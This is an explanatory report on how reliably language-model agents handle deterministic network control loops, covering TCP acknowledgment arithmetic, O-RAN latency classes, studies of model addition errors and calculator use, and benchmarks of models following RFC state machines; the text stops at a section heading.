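# Language model agents in deterministic network control loops: how reliable they are, and what exact tools fix

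## What a network control loop demands of a decision maker

In a network control loop, software repeatedly measures the state of the network, chooses an action and applies it, for as long as the network runs. A laptop downloading a file runs a small loop that works out what to send back after each packet arrives. Other loops span many radio cells and take seconds or minutes per cycle. Most loops run on deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same inputs, and an engineer can identify the rule that produced it.

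A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Researchers have begun to use these models as agents in control loops, in which the model reads a state, chooses an action or a piece of software to call, sees the result and repeats the process. In *Smart-TCP* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent chooses the next step of an internet connection while ordinary code does the arithmetic. Another project lets a model tune the controller that allocates 5G bandwidth. Language models are attractive for this work because fixed rules cope badly with situations their writers didn't anticipate. But the rest of the system depends on getting a legal next step and a correct number on time, thousands of times in a row.

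### TCP as a state machine

The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries web pages, e-mail and file transfers, delivers a reliable, ordered stream of bytes over a network that loses and reorders packets. The current standard, Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (RFC 9293), describes a connection as a state machine, a finite set of states with rules that fix the next state and the action for each event. TCP has eleven states, including CLOSED, which means there is no connection. The events are calls from the application, arriving segments (TCP's name for its packets) and expiring timers. The rules allow a little choice, such as when to combine acknowledgments, but at most points only one action is correct.

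Every segment carries a sequence number, which is the position of its first byte in the stream. Nearly every segment also carries an acknowledgment number, which is the position of the next byte its sender expects to receive. Acknowledgments are cumulative, so an acknowledgment number of 5,000 confirms that every byte before byte 5,000 has arrived. One-bit flags mark a segment's purpose. SYN opens a connection, FIN means the sender has no more data to send, ACK marks the acknowledgment number as valid, and RST (reset) aborts the connection.

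The table follows the standard's examples of opening and closing a connection between two machines, A and B. The closing example is separate, so its numbers don't continue from the opening.

| Phase | Segment | Flags | Sequence | Acknowledgment | A's state afterwards | B's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | A to B | SYN | 100 | none | SYN-SENT | SYN-RECEIVED |
| Handshake | B to A | SYN, ACK | 300 | 101 | ESTABLISHED | SYN-RECEIVED |
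| Handshake | A to B | ACK | 101 | 301 | ESTABLISHED | ESTABLISHED |
| Close | A to B | FIN, ACK | 100 | 300 | FIN-WAIT-1 | CLOSE-WAIT |
| Close | B to A | ACK | 300 | 101 | FIN-WAIT-2 | CLOSE-WAIT |
| Close | B to A | FIN, ACK | 300 | 101 | TIME-WAIT | LAST-ACK |
| Close | A to B | ACK | 101 | 301 | TIME-WAIT | CLOSED |

Each side picks its own starting sequence number and uses the handshake to confirm that the other side has received it. A SYN uses one sequence number, so B answers a SYN numbered 100 with acknowledgment number 101. A FIN also uses one. A bare acknowledgment uses none, because otherwise the two machines would acknowledge each other's acknowledgments forever.

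During data transfer, the sender advances its sequence number by the number of bytes it sends and keeps a copy of each segment in a retransmission queue until an acknowledgment covers it. If no acknowledgment arrives before a timer runs out, the sender resends the segment. When the connection ends, each direction closes separately, and the side that closed first stays in TIME-WAIT for four minutes (twice the standard's maximum segment lifetime) in case its last acknowledgment was lost.

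### One acknowledgment, worked through

Sequence numbers are 32 bits long. They run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then start again at 0, so all arithmetic on them is modulo 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. Suppose a segment arrives in order with sequence number 4,294,966,900 and 1,460 bytes of data, a common full-size load. The receiver has to acknowledge the byte after the last one:

4,294,966,900 + 1,460 = 4,294,968,360

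4,294,968,360 − 4,294,967,296 = 1,064

The first 396 bytes take the last numbers in the range, the other 1,064 take numbers 0 to 1,063, and the next byte due is number 1,064. Such wraparound is normal. Starting numbers are chosen to be hard to predict, so even a short connection can start near the top of the range, and at one gigabit per second a connection goes through the whole range in 34 seconds.

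If the receiver sends a different number, the effect depends on that number's value. The other machine, the peer, compares each acknowledgment with two values it keeps: the oldest unacknowledged byte and the next byte it will send. Suppose the peer has sent this segment and two more of the same size, so its next byte is number 3,984.

An acknowledgment of 10,640, a slip of one digit place, refers to data the peer has never sent. The peer replies with an acknowledgment of its own and drops the segment. An acknowledgment at or before 4,294,966,900 looks like an old duplicate, and the peer can ignore it. Either way, the original data remains unacknowledged. Unless a correct acknowledgment follows, the timer expires and the peer sends the data again, which delays the connection.

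An acknowledgment of 2,524 is worse, because it falls inside the permitted range. The peer accepts it, treats the second segment as received, and deletes its copy. If the network lost that segment, neither TCP endpoint has the data anymore, and the receiver waits for bytes that will never come. This is a silent failure, a wrong action that raises no error and shows up only through its consequences, if at all.

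During the handshake the rules are stricter. An unacceptable acknowledgment there draws a reset, and the half-made connection usually has to start again.

### Why a language model is a different kind of component

This calculation takes one line of code, which adds the two inputs and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the sum. A programmer can prove that the line is correct for every pair of inputs.

A language model produces its answer differently. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. From the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, giving token i a probability of e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. A decoder then picks one token, either by a weighted random draw or by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding,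 or "temperature zero"). It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. If the model outputs the digits of 1,064, it does so because training made them probable in that context. A better model produces wrong digits less often, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the most probable digits are the correct sum. A long number also takes several tokens, and an error in any of them makes the whole number wrong.

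Repeatability is a separate problem. The same prompt can give different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and that order depends partly on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one the model outputs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this effect by rewriting the numerical routines so that batch size no longer mattered. The company obtained 1,000 bit-identical runs from a model with eight billion parameters, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%.

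Repeatability makes faults easier to trace. It does nothing for correctness, since a perfectly repeatable model that answers 2,524 will answer 2,524 every time.

Hydari and Iqbal stress that software parses an agent's output into an action, the action changes the environment, and the next decision starts from the changed state. A stray token that may change only the wording of a chat reply can therefore change an agent's action from dropping a packet to forwarding it.

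### Choosing, computing, checking

The usual remedy for unreliable arithmetic is the tool call, in which ordinary software performs a calculation or action for the model. The prompt lists the available tools, and the model outputs a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The surrounding program recognises the format, runs the tool, and puts the result into the model's context or directly into the outgoing packet.

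With tools available, a protocol step can be split into three jobs: choosing the action (acknowledge, wait or reset), computing the numbers that go with it, and checking the result before it reaches the network. A standalone model produces the actions and numbers itself. Other designs give the computation to an arithmetic unit, deterministic code that computes exact numbers for the model, and the check to a rule checker, deterministic code that accepts, replaces or refuses the proposed action.

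If the model has to copy a number such as 4,294,966,900 into its request to the arithmetic unit, it can miscopy a digit, and the result will be wrong even though the unit's arithmetic is exact. In Smart-TCP, the model only names the task, and the code reads the values from the stored connection state and the received packet, which prevents these copying errors.

Correct numbers also don't improve the choice of action, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and an exact tool can cause a bad decision to take effect. Suppose a model wrongly decides to reset a healthy connection. If the reset carries a sequence number outside the range the peer currently accepts, a peer that follows the standard's protection against forged resets silently drops it, and the transfer continues. But if an arithmetic unit supplies exactly the next sequence number the peer expects, the peer must abort the connection.

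A check catches only the errors it tests for. The peer's range test on acknowledgments, for example, accepts 2,524. A stricter checker on the receiver's side could recompute the number from the bytes that arrived and reject 2,524. But a checker that can recompute the whole step could also perform it, and then the model would add only delay and risk. The case for using a model therefore depends on steps where the rules leave a real choice, or where the right move depends on context that nobody has reduced to rules.

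*SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 bodies of work on systems that interpret requests or make decisions for network control. In 72 of them, no part of the decision ran as deterministic computation.

### How long a loop can wait

A correct answer that arrives late can be as useless as a wrong one, and mobile networks put figures on "late". Open RAN is an approach to building the radio side of a mobile network from interchangeable parts, with software controllers that outside developers can extend. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), written by the industry's O-RAN Alliance and issued by the European standards body, sorts its control loops into time classes:

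- Real-time loops can run in under 10 milliseconds, inside the base station equipment. Radio scheduling, which decides whose data goes out next, belongs here.
- Near-real-time loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, in a dedicated controller close to the base stations.
- Non-real-time loops take 1 second or more, in the management system, which sends policies down to the faster controllers.

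The same document adds that, for stability, loops serving the same purpose must run at significantly different speeds, or they will disturb each other.

Model inference usually takes between a few tenths of a second and a few seconds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, timed seven models that turn an operator's written request into a radio policy. On a working software base station, the models' median times per request ranged from 0.286 to 2.35 seconds, while the two transfers that carry a finished policy to the radio took under 25 milliseconds together. In the larger benchmark, five of the seven models finished within one second on at least 97.4% of calls. The other two, both language models hosted by a provider, did so on 17.9% and 0% of calls. The test conditions favoured speed, since the hosted language models ran with step-by-step reasoning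 switched off or at its lowest setting.

A model that responds in 0.286 seconds can fit the slow end of the near-real-time class, but it takes almost 30 times as long as the 10-millisecond minimum at the fast end. According to the July 2026 survey *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), current inference is too slow for the layers where autonomous control matters most, and smaller models are faster but less accurate. Giwa, Adewole and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM as a Network Operator*, therefore place the model in the non-real-time controller, as is common. For radio scheduling, even an instantaneous model in an external controller could act too late, because the round trip between that controller and the base station's scheduling unit can exceed the time available (*Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, 2026).

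TCP sets no comparable classes, but Smart-TCP's models are far too slow to keep up with a busy gigabit link, which can deliver a full-size segment about every 12 microseconds. The small model takes about 318 milliseconds per packet on average, and the large one takes about 1,034.

Average response times for single requests make a system look faster than it is under load, because requests queue. In their review of 139 bodies of work, Li and colleagues tested a decision step that met a 10-second budget for every isolated request but for none at about five requests per second. They also found claims of fitting a control loop or time budget in 50 of the 139, but matching measurements for only 4 of those claims.

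### Two formulas for reading the results

Experiments on these agents report step accuracy, the share of single decisions that are correct, and end-to-end success, the share of whole sessions or tasks that finish with the required result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n succeed with probability p^n. An agent with 99% step accuracy therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without error, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. To finish 100 steps without error 99% of the time, an agent needs a step accuracy of about 99.99%.

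Multiplying per-step accuracies to estimate end-to-end accuracy assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. If a model fails only on wraparound, all its errors fall in the few sessions that contain one. Without the independence assumption, 99% accuracy on each of 100 steps is compatible with any end-to-end accuracy from 0 to 99%. The rule also treats every error as fatal, whereas TCP recovers from some. It works best as a first estimate, and comparing it with measured end-to-end accuracy can show whether errors cluster or the system repairs them.

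The second formula applies when n independent trials produce no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of this is (1 − q)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

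Smart-TCP completed all 300 test sessions. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%, so the result is compatible with one failure per hundred sessions. At that rate, a run of 100 sessions would pass without a failure only about 37% of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The bound also holds only for conditions like those tested, and the simulated network lost no packets in these 300 sessions.

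## Adding two numbers: how often models err, and what a calculator changes

Acknowledging a TCP segment takes one addition, and neither the sequence number nor the result has more than ten digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models add correctly on their own, and what changes when a model can run code.

### A hundred sums at every length

The researchers, who work at Google, asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They used 100 random pairs of numbers of each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro again, this time allowing it to write and run code. All the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the results don't cover the stronger models of 2026.

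The grading was lenient. The researchers deleted commas from each response and graded only the run of digits closest to the correct sum. When the sum was 1,234, the response "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct. Software that has to turn a response into a packet field can't pick out the right number this way, because it has no correct sum to compare against.

Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, though some models did better at certain lengths than at shorter ones. Bigger models were generally more accurate.

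Results for 60-digit numbers have little bearing on TCP. The paper gives no accuracy figure for ten-digit numbers, but it reports occasional failures on sums of two or three digits and a "nontrivial error rate" for most models at 20 digits. With 100 sums per length, the test was also too small to show that a model was reliable enough for TCP. By the 3/n rule, a model that got all 100 ten-digit sums right could still have a failure rate of 3%, and a TCP connection can need thousands of such sums.

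The study's sums also differ from TCP's because both random numbers always had the same length, whereas a TCP receiver typically adds a number of up to four digits to one of up to ten. Most columns in the receiver's sum contain only one digit, which probably makes it easier.

### Accuracy in exchange for time

Another test used numbers closer in size to TCP's. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2025 on 500 additions and subtractions with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals and negative numbers. They ran several models twice, once with as much step-by-step reasoning as the settings allowed and once with little or none. The table shows four of the eight models.

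| Model | Reasoning | Exactly right | Average tokens per sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0% | 4,761 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6% | 13 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4% | 5,515 |
| Qwen3 235B | none | 64.4% | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | maximal | 92.0% | 3,899 |

Ten-digit whole numbers are probably easier than these. On the other hand, the researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't verify that the proprietary ones didn't, so they treat those models' scores as an upper bound.

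Reasoning reduced GPT-5's errors from about one sum in four to one in 60, but it used 3,779 tokens per sum, 180 times as many as without reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, that takes about 38 seconds, while the slowest near-real-time radio loop allows one second. Harder operations used more tokens, and Kreitner and colleagues give a range of 5,000 to 30,000 for a single calculation. GPT-5 averaged 8,749 tokens for a multiplication, 16,165 for a division and 28,086 for a power or root. At the same speed, a power or root would take nearly five minutes, and GPT-5 got only 46.8% of them exactly right.

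One measure in the same study gives credit for the leading digits before the first error. On that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro with minimal reasoning scored 99.6% on addition, although only 82.2% of its answers were exactly right. Many of its wrong answers must have been nearly right. A nearly right answer is good enough for an estimate, but not for an acknowledgment number, where a small error can do the most damage.

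### Shifted numbers and close carries

Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. Both are easiest to picture in long addition, where you write one number above the other and add the digits column by column.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would meet that criterion about 0.002% of the time.

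A close carry is a column that adds up to exactly 9, just short of a carry, or exactly 10, just enough for one. In 10 + 19 = 29, the ones column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway answers 39. In 11 + 19 = 30, the ones column adds up to 10, and a model that misses the carry answers 20. People avoid the problem by working from right to left, but a model writes its answer from left to right, so it must write the tens digit before the ones digit.

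The next table shows the share of each model's wrong answers that fit one of these two patterns, and how each model splits numbers into tokens.

| Model | Wrong answers explained | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

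These are shares of errors, so a high figure doesn't mean a model errs often. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Some of the remaining wrong answers were runaways, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

Misalignment is linked to how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-5 split a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter last token. Token counts suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 does the same. The sequence number 4294966900 then becomes 429, 496, 690 and 0, and a segment length of 1460 becomes 146 and 0. The 429 is in units of ten million and the 146 is in units of ten, so the model has to use the number of later tokens to work out which digits belong in the same column.

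GPT-5 made fewer misalignment errors when the number's length was a multiple of three, so that every token was full. A ten-digit number leaves one digit over. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same three-digit pattern, and their most common shift was three places, or one token. Gemini and Gemma, which tokenize each digit separately, were usually off by one place. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping digits may help as long as the groups are full.

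### Why close carries are hard

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of addition errors inside a small model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded its internal activations as it wrote each digit. The model got 86.26% of the digits right, and most errors were off by one.

Their explanation starts from a quantity they call the carry potential. A column's carry potential is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The whole-number part is the carry into the column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits total 14 and the ones digits total 11, so the hundreds column has a carry potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and receives a carry of 1.

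Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of this number and rounds it down. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of the true value, the probability of a wrong carry is

Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers carries that the model misses and the second covers carries that it invents. The best fit to the measured errors gave σ ≈ 0.05. At a carry potential of 1.51 the formula predicts practically no errors. It predicts about 16% at 1.05 and about 42% at 1.01. When the sum has only two numbers, a column total of 9 or 10 puts the carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1, so the close carries that Bie and colleagues counted are the cases nearest the threshold.

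The evidence includes experiments on the model as well as a fitted curve. When the researchers pushed the model's activations along the direction associated with a larger carry, its output moved to the next digit, and cases near the threshold needed a smaller push. They also trained small programs to read the column total and the carry from the activations and recompute the digit. This procedure got 96.0% of digits right when given the true carry but 90.5% when given the true column total, which suggests the carry is the weaker part of the calculation. When they used the procedure to repair the model's output without supplying any true values, the best version raised accuracy only from 86.26% to 89.56%.

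A test from November 2026 suggests that the number of carries predicts difficulty poorly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three training checkpoints on different kinds of sum. Their accuracy was 96.8% to 100% when a carry ran through every digit, but 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits looked likely to produce a long chain of carries but didn't. Length mattered even for short numbers, with accuracy of 97.7% to 99.6% at two digits and lower accuracy at four and six.

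### A coin flip at each close carry

If a language model errs on each close carry independently with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. Bie and colleagues tested this independence assumption on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They left out answers with other kinds of error and chose p to match each model's overall error rate. The overall rate therefore couldn't test the assumption, so they looked at where the first error fell. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly i correct close carries before the first error is p(1 − p)^i.

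The measured positions often matched this pattern closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models erred less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts, which is consistent with their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits.

Results for long numbers exaggerate the problem for TCP, because longer sums have more close carries. About 20% of columns in a random sum are close carries, so a sum of two ten-digit numbers has about two. By the formula, if p were 1%, a model would correctly add 86% of sums with 15 close carries and 98% of sums with two. This assumes that p stays the same for short numbers, which the test didn't check, and it leaves out misalignment. An error rate of 2% would still be far too high for a connection with thousands of packets.

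### Multiplication and the models of 2026

Some control decisions need multiplication, for example to scale a share of bandwidth, and the errors there differ from those in addition. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small open-weight models on 16,991 products, the largest being a three-digit number times a four-digit one. Three of the models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and one Gemma 4, came out in 2026. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. All five models are small enough to run on modest hardware, so these figures are a poor guide to what the largest models of 2026 can do.

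The carry formula from addition fitted these errors worse than a flat line would. In the larger Qwen3.5 model, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity as the right digit, against about 44% by chance. The two Gemma and Llama models showed no such pattern. A check for the typical mistakes of one model on one operation could therefore miss those of another model or operation. The larger Qwen3.5 model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a test for plausible size would miss many of them.

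*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) found that larger models also make errors when the numbers are longer. The paper scores the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits in both factors times the number of nonzero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100, and above that score accuracy was often close to zero. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, whether they came as text, images or audio, so the errors came mainly from the calculation. A model can therefore usually pass the right numbers to a calculator, though miscopying even a fraction of a percent of them would matter over thousands of steps.

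### Handing the sum to a calculator

Researchers gave models calculators several years before these measurements. In 2022, TALM trained language models to call outside tools. In 2023, Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models, which write a short program for a word problem and have a Python interpreter run it. Toolformer, from the same year, learned from a handful of examples where to insert calls to a calculator and other tools into its own text. Most commercial models now support tool calls.

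In the Google study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only configuration whose accuracy stayed close to 100% on long numbers. It usually computed the sum with a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when the model answered without using the tool or copied the script's result incorrectly into its answer. Copying errors were possible even though Python's sum was exact, because the model still had to produce the final digits token by token.

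Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models on plain multiplication, on squares of numbers with up to 40 digits, and on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 word problems with large numbers. When the models could decide whether to call a calculator, Qwen3-30B-A3B got practically all the products and squares right but only 61% of the word problems, and Gemma 3 27B got practically all the products right but only 56% of the word problems. In a word problem the model has to work out which calculation to request, and a calculator can't do that for it. A cap of 512 tokens per response may also have held the scores down.

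Llama 3.2 3B gained nothing from the calculator, calling it on all 1,000 squares and getting none of them right. On the word problems, requiring the calculator corrected 10 of the model's wrong answers but made 219 correct ones wrong. The researchers attribute this to how the model uses the tool or works the result into its answer.

### Deciding when to call

A model with optional access to a calculator also has to call it on the right problems. Wu and colleagues tested this by running every problem twice, once without the tool and once with the tool required. They counted a call as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. They then let the model choose whether to call the tool and compared its choices with the useful calls.

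The models' decisions to use the calculator matched poorly with whether it would help. Mistral Small 3.1 skipped the calculator on 305 of the 656 squares where it would have helped, and used it on 204 where it made no improvement. GPT-5.5, the only 2026 frontier model tested, skipped many useful calls on the word problems. It rarely reported that it needed help, yet sometimes called the calculator after reporting that it needed none.

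*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models from the older Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and found that the more common fault was calling tools too often. The tasks ranged from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly reduced calls, including on tasks that required them. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call avoided per task.

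Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool could greatly reduce their accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. Software waiting for a correctly formatted request would receive nothing.

The models' internal activations indicated whether a task needed a tool more accurately than the models' own choices did. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the model began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers used its prediction to write the opening words of the response, the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. The method needs access to the activations, which providers of proprietary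 models don't normally give.

In a fixed protocol step, the model does not need to decide whether to call the calculator. Every acknowledgment requires the same addition, so the surrounding program can run it each time, which prevents the model from skipping the call or miscopying the result.

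## Sixteen protocols: whether models can follow a state machine from its specification

Even when code does the arithmetic, a model in a protocol loop still has to choose the right step. The rules for that choice are in the protocol's specification, usually a long prose document called an RFC. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested how well eight language models could answer questions about those rules.

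The test covered 16 protocols, including TCP, several e-mail protocols and BGP, which routers use to exchange routes. One researcher drew up a reference state machine for each protocol, and the team derived the questions and correct answers from these machines, which have 118 states and 334 transitions in total. The paper gives the total number of questions as 1,482, but its table of protocols implies 1,698, because the table lists one next-state question for every transition.

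### Four questions about one transition

The models had to answer questions about state changes such as those in the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP), which lends a device its internet address. A device with a valid address is in the state BOUND. Partway through the loan, a timer called T1 expires, and the device moves to RENEWING and requests an extension from the server. If the server refuses, the device returns to INIT and starts again. If no reply arrives before a second timer expires, the device moves to REBINDING and sends the request to any server it can reach.

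| Question | Given | Correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state and action | BOUND, T1 expires | RENEWING, send a renewal request | state 0.80, action 0.46, both 0.43 |
| Condition | BOUND, then RENEWING | T1 expires | 0.36 |
| Previous state | T1 expires, now RENEWING | BOUND | 0.44 |
| All paths | from BOUND to INIT | via RENEWING, or via RENEWING and REBINDING | 0.32 |

A path answer also had to include the condition for each step. Each score is the share of answers that automated judges accepted, averaged over all models, all protocols and four levels of help.

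Models were far better at naming the next state than at describing the action that goes with it. An agent on a live network needs to do both, because a DHCP device that moved to RENEWING without sending its request, for example, would wait for a reply that never comes.

### What a clean table changes

At the lowest level of help, the models got no text and relied on what they remembered from training. At the next two levels, they got excerpts from the RFC, chosen either by ChatGPT-5 or by a person. At the highest level, they got a finished transition table, which lists each state and condition with the resulting state and action. The table below shows the range of scores across the eight models.

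| Help given | Next state and action | Condition | Previous state | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25–0.48 | 0.07–0.24 | 0.09–0.41 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Excerpts chosen by a model | 0.33–0.49 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.10–0.47 | 0.05–0.29 |
| Excerpts chosen by a person | 0.41–0.59 | 0.19–0.29 | 0.14–0.55 | 0.03–0.32 |
| Transition table | 0.93–0.95 | 0.69–0.92 | 0.46–0.86 | 0.14–0.82 |

Given the transition table, every model scored about 0.95 on the next state and action, and six of the eight scored at least 0.87 on conditions. No model scored above 0.29 on conditions when given prose instead, even when a person chose the passages. Chen and colleagues found that models often gave only part of a compound condition or included irrelevant text around it. The grading may also explain some of the gap, because a model with the table could copy the reference's wording for a condition, while a model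 with prose had to write its own.

Excerpts chosen by a model added little to what the models had already learned in training. On conditions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.15 with the excerpts and 0.14 without any text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.22 with them and 0.24 without. All 16 protocols are public and well known, whereas a model would not have learned a company's private protocol in training.

The form of the specification also mattered. TCP, whose RFC contains a diagram of the state machine, had the highest average on next states and actions, at 0.74. RTSP, which controls media streams, has only three states, but its RFC lists 33 transitions in dense tables. RTSP averaged 0.30 on next states and actions and 0.09 on conditions.

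### How far to trust the scores

For the first three questions, Chen and colleagues averaged the verdicts of two judges. The first accepted any two answers whose similarity in wording and meaning was above a fixed threshold, and it accepted "Disconnected" as a match for "Connected". The second was Llama 3.3 70B, one of the eight models under test. The two could differ widely. On previous states, Llama's own answers scored 0.43 with the similarity judge and 0.17 with Llama as judge. The three researchers checked 50 verdicts by language models and agreed with 98% of them, so the similarity judge is probably the weaker of the two.

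The path scores have a different problem, which is that the limit of 1,000 tokens per answer may have cut answers short. An answer counted only if it contained exactly the right set of paths. In PPP, a protocol for direct links between two machines, an average pair of states has 33 paths between them, and an average path consists of about 12 states and conditions. A full answer therefore has around 400 items and can't fit under the cap unless each takes fewer than three tokens on average. With the transition table, 89% of the PPP paths that Gemini 3 Flash listed were valid, but they covered only 17% of the correct ones, as one would expect if the cap had cut its answers short. The researchers tested a higher cap only on conditions, where answers are short, and it raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.31 to 0.34.

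The reference machines may also contain errors. For protocols whose rules are scattered through prose, the researcher started from the machines in an earlier benchmark, *PSMBENCH* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), and corrected the mistakes they found. *PSMBENCH* tested nine models on extracting state machines from 14 RFCs. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items extracted, were 0.82 for states and 0.38 for transitions.

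*RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in several of the benchmark's reference machines. The one for NNTP, a newsgroup protocol, fixes the order of commands, although the RFC allows any order. It has 16 transitions, while *RFC2TLA+* extracted 201 from the same RFC. RFCLLM's NNTP machine has only 14, so a model that understood the RFC could lose marks for correct answers. NNTP had the lowest average score of all 16 protocols on previous states, at 0.25.

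All eight models have newer successors, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 read an RFC. But the advantage of the transition table is too large to be sampling error. On next states and actions, the models averaged 0.945 with the table and 0.516 with excerpts chosen by a person, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart.

### A transition table is almost a program

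A short program can look up the current state and event in a transition table and return the correct next state and action for every listed case in a fraction of a millisecond. Given the same table, the models averaged 0.945. If that were their accuracy at each step, and errors were independent, they would have about a 57% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. Smart-TCP's near-perfect state prediction shows that fine-tuning can do much better, but a lookup needs no training.

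Newer models also make mistakes when they execute a table step by step. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines by Large Language Models* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the tables of 116 random Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its table fixes the next move for every combination of state and symbol. The models carried out one step at a time, and each run ended at the first mistake or when the machine halted, after 8 to 128 steps.

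The share of runs without a mistake fell sharply after 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it could see its earlier steps, but even then, from step 60 onwards, fewer than a quarter of the runs still going had no errors. If errors were independent, that would mean an accuracy of about 98% per step. The models also had to copy the whole tape at every step, which a protocol agent doesn't have to do, so some of the mistakes may have been copying errors. Gemini's runs cost $1.71 each on average. The researchers' software includes an ordinary Python program that runs the same machines.

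*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests some of the latest models on a related skill. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models had to work out the final values of several variables after a long list of updates. They did well when each update set a variable directly to a new value. When updates added to a variable's current value or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

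A TCP sequence number is the harder kind of variable to track because each segment with data adds to it. An agent that had to work out the current number from a long log of past packets would face the kind of task these models failed. This is another reason to keep the connection state in code, as Smart-TCP does.

### Writing the table once

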